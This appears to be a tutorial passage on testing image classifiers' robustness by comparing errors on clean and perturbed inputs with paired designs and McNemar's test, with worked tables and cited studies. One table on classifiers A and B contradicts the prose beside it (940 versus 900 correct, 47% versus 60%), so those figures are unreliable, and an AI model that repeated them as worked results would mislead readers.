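# Testing a Classifier's Robustness by Comparing Its Errors on Clean and Perturbed Inputs

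## What is compared, and what a paired test is

Robustness testing checks whether a classifier keeps its accuracy when its inputs change in ways that should not matter. A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the name of the object in a photograph, or "junk" or "not junk" for an email. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gives the example of an instrument that sorts blood cells. An expert labels a large collection of cells by hand, a learning algorithm builds a classifier from some of them, and the makers measure its accuracy on the rest, which are the test set. The expert's answer for each cell is its reference label. A mislabelled item is one for which the classifier's answer differs from the reference label, and the error rate is the share of the test set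 that the classifier mislabels.

A robustness experiment runs a classifier on the same test set twice, first on the original items (the clean inputs) and then on those items after the experimenter has altered them (the perturbed inputs). The classifier usually makes more errors on the perturbed inputs, and the experimenter wants to know whether the increase is larger than sampling variation could explain.

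### Random and worst-case perturbations

A perturbation is a deliberate alteration of an input, such as noise added to the pixels of a photograph or a new wording for a question. The experimenter normally sets a perturbation budget, the largest alteration allowed. For images this is often a maximum change per pixel.

There are two ways to choose an alteration within the budget. A random perturbation comes from a random number generator and does not depend on the classifier. A worst-case perturbation comes from a search for an alteration that makes this particular classifier fail. Researchers call the search an attack and the altered input an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes these inputs as the result of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

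Changing a classifier's answer can take a much larger change to the image in a random direction than in the worst-case direction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, looked for the smallest change of each kind that would alter the label of a photograph correctly classified as "Cauliflower". Random noise changed the label to "Artichoke" only when it was strong enough for anyone to see, while a worst-case search produced the same wrong label with a change far too small to notice. Their theory predicts that the random change must be larger by about the square root of the number of values in the image, a factor of close to 400 here, provided that the boundary between the classes is fairly flat.

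The reason is easiest to see in a classifier that multiplies each of *d* pixel values by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose the weights have average size *w* and no pixel may change by more than ε. An attacker who knows the weights can push every pixel in the direction that favours a wrong class, which changes the score by ε·*w*·*d*. If the direction is chosen at random for each pixel, the changes mostly cancel, and their total is typically only about ε·*w*·√*d*. The attacker therefore does better by a factor of roughly √*d*, which is large for any ordinary image. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave enough like a weighted sum for the same thing to happen.

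Experiments on handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, show that small worst-case changes can cause more errors than much larger random noise. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them still received the right label. Worst-case changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Newer networks are also vulnerable to worst-case changes. In *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a small digit classifier's accuracy fell from 98.63% on clean images to 32.47% after an attack with a budget of 0.15. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) reports that a standard network had an accuracy of 0% under two strong attacks and 59% under random noise, although the two kinds of perturbation were not matched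 in size.

So "the classifier is robust to perturbation" means little until the experimenter has named the kind of perturbation and the budget.

### What chance means here

A test set is a sample. The same classifier would make a slightly different number of errors on another 1,000 photographs gathered in the same way, because the new set would contain a few more or a few fewer difficult pictures. Statisticians call this variation sampling error, where "error" does not mean a mistake.

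Suppose a classifier mislabels 60 of 1,000 photographs, an error rate of 6.0%. Its true error rate, over all the photographs it might ever be given, is probably near 6%, but we can't determine it exactly from a sample. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, and here the 95% confidence interval is about 4.5% to 7.5%. If many people each drew their own sample and calculated an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate.

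The null hypothesis is the explanation the experimenter hopes to rule out. Here, it is that the classifier's error rate over all the inputs it could meet is the same with and without the perturbation, so any gap in the sample is due to chance. The p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

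Before the experiment, the experimenter chooses a significance level, usually 0.05. A result is statistically significant if its p-value is below that level. This limits false alarms, which are called Type I errors. If the perturbation makes no difference, a sound test at the 0.05 level will wrongly find one in at most about 5% of experiments.

The p-value calculation assumes that the perturbation is harmless, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that it is. A tiny p-value also doesn't mean the effect is large. With a million test inputs, an accuracy loss of a tenth of a percentage point can give a tiny p-value even if the loss is too small to matter in practice.

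A test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size when one exists, and experimenters commonly plan for 80%. Power depends heavily on the number of inputs. On 40 photographs, a rise of 2.5 percentage points in the error rate is one extra error, which no test can distinguish from chance. A non-significant result from such a small experiment is not evidence of robustness.

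### Why the same inputs go through twice

An experimenter could draw 1,000 photographs for the clean run and a separate 1,000 for the perturbed run. This unpaired design would work, but it would be inefficient. Some photographs are harder to classify than others because they are dark, cluttered or badly cropped. If the classifier mislabels 6% of all photographs without any perturbation, each set will contain about 60 of these hard photographs, but rarely exactly 60. The two sets will typically differ by ten or so (√(2 × 1,000 × 0.06 × 0.94) ≈ 10.6) even before the perturbation is applied, and this noise makes the perturbation's effect harder to detect.

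A paired design tests the classifier on the same photographs twice, once clean and once perturbed. A photograph that is hard even when clean is in both runs, so its difficulty cancels out in the comparison. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, two runs on the clean set would show no difference, so any change between the clean and perturbed runs must come from the perturbation.

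Pairing removes the difference in difficulty between two separate sets of photographs, which is often the largest source of chance variation, but some remains. The sample may happen to contain a larger share of photographs that the perturbation affects than the wider population does, and if the perturbation is random, another draw might affect different ones.

Here, "paired" refers to testing one classifier on two versions of every input, clean and perturbed. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) uses "paired evaluation" for a design with matched inputs, which is the same sense. The word can mislead because people also use it for comparisons of two models on one test set.

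The analysis must also account for the pairing. The textbook test for the difference between two proportions assumes that the two error rates are independent, but Dietterich points out that this assumption fails when both are measured on the same test set. If the same items tend to go wrong in both runs, the test overestimates the role of chance and misses real differences. In his experiments with real learning algorithms and realistic data, the test had an acceptable rate of false alarms but low power. It sometimes raised too many false alarms when he simulated pairs of algorithms in which the examples that were hard for one were easy for the other. Clean and perturbed copies of one image are usually much closer to the case of shared difficulty, so the likely error from ignoring the pairing is a missed effect.

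### A table of 1,000 images

For example, a classifier might label 1,000 test images twice, once clean and once after a random perturbation that can correct errors or cause them. Each label is right or wrong, so each image has one of four possible combinations of outcomes.

| | Right when perturbed | Wrong when perturbed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right when clean** | 905 | 35 (broken) | 940 |
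| **Wrong when clean** | 10 (repaired) | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

The classifier made 60 errors on the clean images and 85 on the perturbed ones. The 35 images it got right when clean and wrong when perturbed are called broken items, and their number is *b*. The 10 images it got wrong when clean and right when perturbed are called repaired items, and their number is *c*. Repairs are common with random perturbations because a small random change can move an image from just on the wrong side of the boundary between two classes to the right side.

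The error increase is (*b* − *c*) / *n*, where *n* is the number of inputs. Here it is (35 − 10) / 1,000, or 2.5 percentage points. The 905 images classified correctly both times and the 50 misclassified both times add nothing to it. The classifier may have changed its answer from one wrong class to another on some of the 50, but this table does not record that. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* tracks changes of label as well as correctness and sorts inputs into five groups instead of four.

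The two totals, 60 and 85, do not determine *b* and *c*. They fix only the difference between them, which must be 25. Anything from no repaired images to 60 repaired images is consistent with the same pair of totals, and these are three of the 61 possibilities:

| Broken (*b*) | Repaired (*c*) | Wrong both times | Right both times | Clean errors | Perturbed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 60 | 915 | 60 | 85 |
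| 35 | 10 | 50 | 905 | 60 | 85 |
| 85 | 60 | 0 | 855 | 60 | 85 |

With 25 broken images and none repaired, every change was harmful, which would hardly ever happen by chance. With 85 broken and 60 repaired, the perturbation changed the outcome for 145 images and the two directions came fairly close to balancing, so chance could much more easily explain the surplus of 25. The classifier would also be far less stable in the second case, though its accuracy fell by the same amount.

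Experimenters should therefore save the outcome for every item in both runs. Keeping only the two accuracies discards the pairing, and readers of a paper that reports only those accuracies usually cannot reconstruct it.

### Where the method comes from

The standard test for a table like this is McNemar's test, which compares *b* with *c* and ignores the other two cells. *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (McNemar, 1947) gave two formulas for judging whether two percentages differ significantly when they are correlated, as they are when both come from the same group of people.

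Speech recognition researchers took up the test four decades later. In *Some statistical issues in the comparison of speech recognition algorithms*, Gillick and Cox (1989) proposed it for comparing two algorithms on the same data, provided each algorithm's errors are independent of one another. They found it best suited to isolated-word recognition and recommended a different matched-pairs test for connected speech, where errors may not be independent. In *Significance tests for comparing speech recognizer performance using small test sets*, Marcus (1989) cited their proposal and suggested alternatives that also use each recognizer's confidence.

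Dietterich's 1998 comparison of five tests gave machine learning researchers a reason to adopt McNemar's test. It needs only one trained version of each classifier, while several rival methods require repeated training. Dietterich concluded that, of the five, only McNemar's test had an acceptable rate of false alarms for algorithms that researchers can run only once.

All of this work compared two classifiers on the same inputs. A robustness experiment compares one classifier on two versions of the inputs, and the same calculation works because the test needs only two yes-or-no outcomes per item. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the test to models that answer questions about breast scans, counting the answers that flip from correct to wrong and from wrong to correct when the question is reworded or the answer options are reshuffled.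 The outcome can also be something other than correctness, as in *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), where it is whether all the annotators, human or machine, agree with one another before and after a perturbation.

When a paired test compares two classifiers, either one might be better, so the null hypothesis of no difference is plausible. It is also plausible when the test compares one classifier's errors on clean and randomly perturbed inputs, but not when the perturbations come from a worst-case search that can only add errors.

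## Planning the experiment: the claim, the inputs and the perturbed copies

The experimenter should write down the claim before choosing any inputs, because the claim determines what to count and what the null hypothesis is. Most robustness experiments test one of four claims.

| Claim | Null hypothesis | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| The perturbation changes the error rate | The error rate is the same on clean and perturbed inputs | Broken and repaired items |
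| Robust accuracy is at least X | Robust accuracy is below X | Items still right under attack, out of all inputs |
| The loss of accuracy is smaller than a margin | The loss is as large as the margin or larger | Broken and repaired items, and all inputs |
| Classifier A withstands the perturbation better than classifier B | A and B withstand it equally well | Both classifiers' outcomes on every item |

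To show that a classifier is robust, one should not rely on a test for a change in the error rate, because a small experiment can easily miss a real change. For a claim about X or about a margin, the null hypothesis is that the classifier is not robust enough, so a small experiment rightly leaves the claim unproven.

One run can support the claims that a perturbation reduces accuracy and that the reduction is smaller than a margin chosen before the run. In the example of 1,000 images, the perturbation made 35 correct predictions wrong and 10 wrong predictions correct, a difference that is hard to explain by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the loss of accuracy runs from about 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points, so it lies above zero and below a margin of five points.

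A claim that robust accuracy is at least X is harder to support when the perturbations come from an attack, because the attack may miss some that would have caused errors. The measured accuracy can then be too high, however many inputs are tested. To compare two classifiers, the experimenter should run the attack separately against each one, since the worst perturbation for one is usually not the worst for the other.

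### Drawing the inputs

If running the whole test set takes too much compute, the experimenter needs a random sample of it. Taking the first 1,000 items is risky because the files are often sorted. The validation set of ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 50 pictures per class. If the files are sorted by class, the first 1,000 cover only 20 classes, all fish or birds.

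A better method is to give every item an identifier and have a random number generator pick the sample. Starting the generator from the same number, called the seed, always produces the same picks, so anyone with the seed and the code can draw the sample again. The experimenter should draw the sample before anyone looks at the classifier's answers. The right sample size depends on the effect the experimenter wants to detect, and 1,000 is only an example.

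If there are many classes, a purely random sample may leave some out. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, used 20,480 ImageNet validation images and made sure that every class appeared, though not equally often. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey about 1,000 bird photographs, five picked at random from each class.

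Testing equal numbers of inputs from each class can distort the result when the classes are not equally common. Suppose 90% of a mailbox is ordinary mail and 10% is junk, and a perturbation raises the error rate by 1 point on ordinary mail and by 10 points on junk. The error rate rises by 5.5 points on a sample with equal numbers of each, but by only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 points over the whole mailbox. The experimenter can sample each class in proportion to its size, or weight the class results by class size afterwards.

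The items should also be independent. Ten frames from one video tend to succeed or fail together, and a test that treats them as ten separate inputs will usually give a p-value that is too small.

### All inputs, or only those labelled correctly when clean

Some experimenters report results for all inputs, and others only for the inputs that the classifier labelled correctly when clean. The choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose two classifiers label the same 1,000 images, and an attack then tries to make each classifier mislabel the images it got right. Classifier A labels 900 images correctly when clean and 600 of those after the attack, while classifier B labels 700 correctly when clean and 560 of those after the attack. Over all images, A is more accurate under attack (60% against 56%), but B keeps a larger share of its correct labels (80% against 67%).

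| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 940 | 700 |
| Broken by the attack | 470 | 280 |
| Still right under attack | 470 | 420 |
| Robust accuracy (out of 1,000) | 47% | 42% |
| Flip rate (out of those right when clean) | 50% | 40% |
| Error increase | 47 points | 28 points |

A has the higher robust accuracy, while B has the lower flip rate and the smaller error increase. B has fewer correct predictions for the attack to change because it misclassified 300 images before the attack. The claim "A withstands the attack better than B" is therefore testable only once the experimenter names the measure. Robust accuracy is usually the better measure for someone deciding which classifier to use, because it counts every input the classifier gets wrong.

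Names for these figures vary. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, a documentation page for a software library that tests classifiers under attack, calls performance under attack "robust" when it is measured on all samples and "adversarial" when it is measured only on samples that were right before the attack. In the example, B's adversarial accuracy is 420 / 700, or 60%. The page suggests judging robustness by subtracting either figure from clean accuracy, but only the robust figure gives the true loss. For B, that loss is 70% minus 42%, or 28 points. Subtracting adversarial accuracy gives 10 points, which does not measure a loss because the two percentages have different denominators.

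Dropping the inputs that the classifier got wrong when clean distorts the result more if the perturbation is random. In the earlier table of 1,000 images, the classifier got 940 right when clean and then got 35 of those wrong when perturbed, a flip rate of 3.7%. The ten repaired images are not among the 940, so testing only the 940 would make the perturbation look as if it could only do harm.

When the perturbation is an attack, there is usually no need to perturb items the classifier already misclassifies. Skipping them saves computing time and doesn't change the result, as long as they still count as errors in the total.

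### What population the result applies to

A confidence interval applies to inputs gathered in the same way as the sample. If the sample comes from the ImageNet validation set, the result applies to photographs collected by ImageNet's procedure but may not apply to pictures from a factory camera.

Even a careful repeat of the collection procedure can give a different mixture of pictures. Researchers built the ImageNetV2 test set by following ImageNet's original collection method, but classifiers scored lower on it. According to *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), a substantial part of the drop came from ImageNetV2 having more pictures with several valid labels, not from classifier failures.

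Filtering also narrows the population. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) kept 2,966 ImageNet validation images for *SCOOTER*, a study of how people see altered images. Each image showed exactly one ImageNet object, and their chosen classifier labelled it correctly with high confidence. That suited their purpose, but such images are easy to classify, so a flip rate measured on them would probably be too low for photographs in general.

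### Making the perturbed copies

Before the run, the experimenter should fix the type of perturbation, the budget and the random seed. Someone who tries several kinds of noise and reports the one that gave a significant result is more likely to report a difference that arose by chance.

The plan should specify how to measure the budget, because a limit on the change to each colour value allows a different set of images from a limit on the total (Euclidean) size of the change. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a per-value budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by about 3% of its range.

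The plan should also say what happens to pixel values that leave the valid range. Sutton and colleagues clipped these values when they printed their pictures but not when they classified them, so some of the inputs to their classifiers were not valid images. That is reasonable in a study of geometry, but an experiment about photographs that a camera could produce should clip the values before classification.

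Each perturbed copy should keep the identifier of its clean original. Programs often shuffle items or process them in batches, and if the experimenter matches the two runs by position, a shuffle will pair photographs with copies of other photographs. The two accuracies will still look right, but *b* and *c* will be meaningless. The experimenter can do a quick check by classifying the clean inputs twice before the experiment, which should give no broken or repaired items unless the classifier's answers vary.

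The log needs one row per item, with the identifier, the reference label, the classes predicted for the clean and perturbed inputs, the seed and the size of the perturbation. Storing the predicted classes, and not only "right" or "wrong", lets the experimenter rescore the run if a reference label is later found to be wrong. The simplest design uses one perturbed copy of each item. Using several random copies requires a different analysis.

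### Random perturbations rarely find the errors that attacks find

The choice between random and worst-case perturbations is one of the most important decisions in the plan. Sutton and colleagues measured both on the same images, using two pretrained ImageNet classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG19.

One study of ResNet50 and VGG19 took each image that the classifier labelled correctly and calculated the direction of change that most increased the classifier's error score. It then tried 256 step sizes in that direction and kept the smallest one that changed the label. This search succeeded on 94.2% of the correctly labelled images for ResNet50 and 97.1% for VGG19. For each image where it succeeded, the study also tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to ten times the size of the successful attack. At least one of them changed the label for only 2.5% of these images with ResNet50 and 1.4% with VGG19.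 Random perturbations of up to five times the size of the attack caused almost no errors.

The attack's success rates are percentages of the correctly labelled images, but the rates for random perturbations are percentages of the images that the attack broke. ResNet50 labelled about 14,500 of the 20,480 clean images correctly, and the attack broke about 13,660 of those. Random perturbations broke about 340 of the 13,660, or 1.7% of all the images, with 2,000 attempts per image. A typical robustness experiment makes one attempt per image and would find fewer errors.

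The gap was smaller on smaller images. In tests on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, the attack broke a median of about 90% of the correctly labelled test images. Random perturbations up to five times larger broke 2.6% of those, and random perturbations up to ten times larger broke 41%. The researchers suggest that the difference comes from the number of values in an image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 150,528 for ImageNet inputs. This fits the square-root prediction of Fawzi and colleagues.

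There are two reasons for caution about the 94% and 97%. First, the attack's changes were small compared with the random ones but not always tiny. For ResNet50, the label changed for 93.3% of images under a perturbation of less than 0.1 per value on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.1 is about three times the common budget of 8/255. Second, the researchers counted any change of label as an error, and they note that some ImageNet classes have nearly the same meaning. Neither point explains why much larger random changes had so little effect.

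An experimenter who tests only random noise can therefore make a claim about random noise, but the result is almost no evidence about attacks.

### Wrong reference labels

The counts *b* and *c* depend on the reference labels, some of which are wrong. In a re-annotation of 625 ImageNet classes, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found that about 5% of the images had no correct ImageNet label. Choosing a newer test set may not avoid the problem, because *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) found that ImageNet's annotation errors carry over into test sets derived from it.

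Suppose a photograph shows a goldfinch but its reference label is "brambling", another bird. If the classifier answers "goldfinch" on both the clean and perturbed copies, the photograph counts as wrong both times and does not affect *b* or *c*. If the perturbation changes the answer from "goldfinch" to "brambling", the photograph counts as repaired, although the classifier has gone from right to wrong. If the answer changes the other way, the photograph counts as broken.

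The classifier probably gives the same answer to the clean and perturbed versions of most mislabelled inputs, so label errors have a limited effect on an estimate of the error increase. They matter more for a claim that robust accuracy is at least X. If 5% of the reference labels are wrong, a flawless classifier scores 95%, and no experiment using those labels can show that it reaches 96%.

Pictures with several valid labels cause a different error. If a photograph shows a laptop on a desk and the perturbation changes the answer from "laptop" to "desk", the item counts as broken although both answers are right. Fazlija and colleagues exclude such pictures from their definition of a successful attack, so that an attacker can't claim success by moving the classifier from one correct answer to another.

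Correcting labels can change many individual outcomes while barely changing accuracy. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined test sets of pictures that classifiers tend to get wrong, where label errors are especially common. On one group of ImageNet pictures, correcting the labels turned 26% of a model's errors into successes and 13% of its successes into errors. Its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. A paired test uses the individual outcomes, so *b* and *c* can change even when accuracy is stable.

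Comparisons between classifiers seem to survive label errors better than absolute figures do. On a sample of 598 images, *Hard or Mislabeled?* found that accepting corrected labels as well as the original ones raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. An older study, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), compared 34 models and found that rankings changed a great deal on the images with wrong labels. Removing those images from the full ImageNet validation set left the ranking by top-5 accuracy unchanged. (Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the true class is among the model's five best guesses.)

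Whoever checks the labels should look at a random selection of all the items, without knowing which ones the classifier got wrong. Checking the labels of only the broken items, where label errors are easiest to find, can only make the classifier look more robust.

### Perturbations that change the true class

The experiment assumes that the perturbation doesn't change the right answer. A large enough perturbation budget makes this false, since altering a few pixels can turn an 8 into a 3.

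If a perturbation changes an input's true class and the classifier keeps its old answer, that answer is scored as correct even though it is now wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports an experiment on 100 handwritten test digits, each altered by up to 0.4 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 in an attempt to make it look like a different digit. For 37 of them, at least 70% of human readers agreed on a new digit.

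They then tested a classifier mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the test set under any change of that size. It matched the original labels on 96% of the altered digits but the readers' labels on only 63%. On 50 digits that one researcher had altered by hand, it matched the readers' labels on 12%. The proof was correct, but it relied on the original labels, which were no longer right for many of the altered images.

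The opposite error makes a classifier look too fragile. If a perturbation changes the true class or makes the object unrecognisable, the classifier should neither get credit for giving the old label nor be faulted for giving another. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) looked at a CIFAR-10 classifier that mislabelled 2,629 of 10,000 test images under a strong attack with a budget of 8/255. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to name the object in each mislabelled image. They judged 727 of the images invalid because they showed no clear object or showed one from the wrong class. Excluding these images raised the classifier's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

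The higher figure is probably somewhat too favourable. The raters looked only at images that the classifier got wrong, so they could remove errors but not any invalid images among the 7,371 it got right. The raters also belonged to the team that built the classifier, although they used a fixed rule, which counted an image as valid if two of the four raters named it correctly or if one did so with high confidence.

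### Asking people to check the perturbed images

People can check whether a perturbation preserves the true class by looking at a sample of the perturbed images and saying what they see. The sample should include both images the classifier got wrong and images it got right. Suppose the attack caused classifier A to misclassify 470 images and left 470 correctly classified. Raters look at 100 of each and find that 10 of the misclassified images and 2 of the correctly classified ones no longer show the original class. Scaled up, about 47 misclassified images and 9 correctly classified ones are invalid. Robust accuracy over the valid images is then (470 − 9) / (1,000 − 56), or about 48.8%, compared with 47% before the check.

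The mixture should also include clean images. In the study of handwritten digits, 40 people each read 100 digits, half of them clean. All the readers agreed on 98 of the 100 clean digits, so their disagreements about the altered ones must have come mostly from the alterations. Raters should not see the clean version of an image before the perturbed one, because they would remember the answer. The CIFAR-10 raters avoided this by judging all the attacked images first.

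Checking a small number of perturbed images gives only a rough estimate of how many keep their original class. In *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023), 60 people judged images from an attack that made fairly large changes, and the majority still named the right class for 94% of the modified photographs. With 50 such photographs, the 95% confidence interval is about 84% to 98%. Adding more raters makes the majority's answer for each image more reliable but does not narrow this interval much, because its width depends mainly on the number of images.

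The most detailed published design for a human check is SCOOTER, which Fazlija and colleagues developed for attacks that are not limited by a pixel budget, such as those that recolour a wall. Participants first take a five-item colour-blindness test and a six-item test of whether they understand the task. They then rate 106 images on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" (−2) to "definitely real" (+2). Fifty images are real, fifty come from the attack, and six are attention checks. Three of the checks are obviously altered, and the other three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer.

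The researchers recommend about 50 usable participants for each attack, at a cost of roughly £215. They had to invite many more people than they needed, since only 74 of the 128 invited to their first experiment gave usable answers.

The analysis follows the same logic as testing whether a loss is smaller than a margin. The null hypothesis is that the average ratings of real and modified images differ by more than 0.2 points, and an attack counts as unnoticeable only if the data reject that hypothesis. None of the six attacks, tested with 346 participants in all, passed this test. Images from the attack that came closest had an average rating of −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real images in the same experiment.

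SCOOTER measures whether people notice an edit, not whether the edit changed the class. A photo of a cat with a green tint is obviously edited but still shows a cat. To check the reference labels, an experimenter can keep SCOOTER's screening and attention checks but should replace the rating scale with a question about what the image shows.

### Using the same test set again

A test set gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate only if nobody has used it to build the classifier. Researchers often break this rule indirectly by trying many versions of a classifier, keeping the one that scores best on the test set, and publishing that score. Some of that version's advantage is luck on those particular images, so the published error rate is probably too low. This is called overfitting to the test set. The same thing happens in a robustness experiment if someone adjusts a defence until its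 robust accuracy rises on the images used for the reported results.

Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, devised a test for overfitting to the test set that needs no new data. Its null hypothesis is that the classifier is independent of the test set. The test compares two estimates of the same ordinary error rate, one from the original images and one from images that an attack has altered.

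The attack shifts each correctly classified image by up to five pixels, looking for a shift that makes the classifier fail. It leaves images that are already misclassified unchanged. The attacked set has many more errors than the original set, so each error needs a smaller weight. If the attack would turn *n* different images into the same misclassified image, an error on that image has a weight of 1 / (1 + *n*).

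Suppose that three pictures differ only by a small shift and are equally common in the population, and that the classifier gets two right and one wrong, for an error rate of 1/3. The attack shifts both correctly classified pictures until they match the misclassified one, so *n* is 2. The classifier now gets all three wrong, but each error has a weight of 1/3. The weighted errors add up to one error among three pictures, so the estimate is still 1/3.

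If the classifier is independent of the test set, the ordinary and weighted estimates of its error rate should differ only by chance. If someone has tuned it on the test set, it will tend to be right on the exact test images and wrong on some of their shifted copies. The ordinary estimate will then be too low and the weighted one should be less affected, so a large gap between them is evidence of overfitting.

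The researchers calculate the difference between the two estimates image by image, which makes the test much more sensitive. They tried it on the 1,271,167 images used to train the ImageNet classifier VGG16, where overfitting was certain. Separate confidence intervals for the two error rates overlapped and gave no evidence of overfitting, but the paired test rejected independence with a p-value of about 0.000006.

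On the ImageNet test set, the paired test gave a p-value of 0.96 for VGG16 and 1 for a second classifier that Werpachowski and colleagues had retrained 120 times. They read these results as agreeing with other work that found no overfitting to that test set, but point out that the test may be too weak to find it. When they applied it to samples of the training images about the size of the test set, it detected no overfitting there either, although the classifier had learned from those images.

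The method also works only if the shifted image is as likely to occur as the original. This rules out datasets in which the object is always in the centre, such as CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits.

Preventing the problem is easier than detecting it. The experimenter can choose the perturbation, the budget and the attack's settings using one set of images, and keep another set unused until the final run.

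## Testing the error counts when a perturbation can help or hurt

Noise, compression, blur and rewording alter an input without regard to the classifier, so they can correct its mistakes as well as cause new ones. Compression may smear the stripes that identified a zebra in one photograph and remove a speckle that had caused an error in another. To test whether such a perturbation changes the error rate, the experimenter compares the number of broken items, *b*, with the number of repaired items, *c*.

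### Deriving McNemar's test

The null hypothesis is that the classifier has the same error rate on clean and perturbed inputs. Items that it gets wrong both times add equally to the two rates, so the rates are equal exactly when the perturbation is as likely to break an input (turn a correct classification into an error) as to repair one (turn an error into a correct classification).

The test uses only the *m* = *b* + *c* items whose outcome changed. Under the null hypothesis, each is equally likely to have been broken or repaired, so if the items are independent, *b* follows the binomial distribution for *m* tosses of a fair coin. In the running example, the outcome changed for 45 images, 35 of them for the worse, and the p-value is the probability that 45 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 35 to 10.

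The number of heads in *m* tosses has a mean of *m*/2 and a standard deviation of √*m*/2. For 45 tosses these are 22.5 and 3.35, so 35 heads is 12.5 above the mean, or 3.73 standard deviations. In general:

*z* = (*b* − *m*/2) / (√*m*/2) = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

The two-sided p-value is about 0.0002, the fraction of the area under a normal curve that lies more than 3.73 standard deviations from the mean in either direction. Because the test is two-sided, it can detect a perturbation that lowers the error rate as well as one that raises it. Some programs report *z*², here 13.9, and compare it with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives the same p-value.

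The coin tosses stand for sampling error, which remains even when the classifier always gives the same answer to the same file.

The formula does not use the 955 images whose outcome stayed the same, so *b* = 35 and *c* = 10 give the same p-value in a test set of 1,000 as in one of 100,000, although accuracy falls by 2.5 points in the first and 0.025 points in the second. The teaching page *McNemar's Test* calls the method a sign test in disguise, because it amounts to marking each change in one direction with a plus and each change in the other with a minus, then counting the signs.

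### Four ways to calculate the p-value

The normal curve is only an approximation to the coin-tossing probabilities, and there are several ways to improve on it or adjust it.

The version above, *z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*), is the asymptotic test.

The exact test adds the binomial probabilities directly instead of using the normal curve. The probability of exactly *i* repaired items among 45 is C(45, *i*) / 2⁴⁵, where C(45, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from 45. Adding these from *i* = 0 to *i* = 10 gives 0.000124, and doubling the sum to count both directions gives p = 0.00025.

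The mid-p test subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. A split of exactly 35 to 10 has a probability of 0.00009, so the mid-p value is 0.00025 − 0.00009 = 0.00016.

The continuity-corrected test reduces the difference between *b* and *c* by one before dividing, which gives 24 / √45 = 3.58 and p = 0.00035. Edwards proposed it in 1948 to bring the normal approximation closer to the exact test.

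With 35 broken and 10 repaired, all four lead to the same conclusion. Their conclusions can differ when the result is closer to the threshold, as in the other two columns of this table.

| Version | 35 against 10 | 32 against 18 | 7 against 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 0.00019 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Continuity-corrected | 0.00035 | 0.066 | 0.077 |
| Exact | 0.00025 | 0.065 | 0.070 |
| Mid-p | 0.00016 | 0.049 | 0.039 |

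The last column comes from a medical example in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013). Doctors tested 21 children for over-reactive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven had developed the condition and one had lost it. At the usual 0.05 level, this change is significant under some versions of the test but not others.

The exact test is conservative because counts are whole numbers, so only certain p-values are possible. With eight changed items, a split of 8 to 0 has an exact p-value of 0.008, and the next most uneven split, 7 to 1, has 0.070. An experimenter testing at the 0.05 level can therefore reject the null hypothesis only when all eight changes go the same way, which happens in 0.8% of experiments when the null hypothesis is true. This is well below the 5% false alarm rate the experimenter was willing to accept, and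 the test misses more real effects as a result. With five or fewer changed items, the exact test cannot reach significance at this level.

The mid-p test also rejects at 7 to 1, and eight tosses give a split at least that uneven 7% of the time. That false-alarm rate would be too high if every sample had eight changed items, but the number isn't fixed in advance. With ten changes, for example, the mid-p test rejects only at 9 to 1 or 10 to 0, which happens about 2% of the time. The false-alarm rate that matters is an average over all the numbers of changes that could have occurred.

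Fagerland and colleagues calculated that average for 9,595 scenarios, covering 19 sample sizes from 10 to 100 pairs, 101 values for the two equal success rates, and five strengths of association between the members of a pair. For each scenario, they listed every possible table of results and added up the probabilities of those that would be significant under a test, rather than simulating. They also worked out how many pairs each version needs to detect a real difference. The last column of the table below gives the number needed for 80% power when the true difference is 25 percentage points, averaged over 15 settings.

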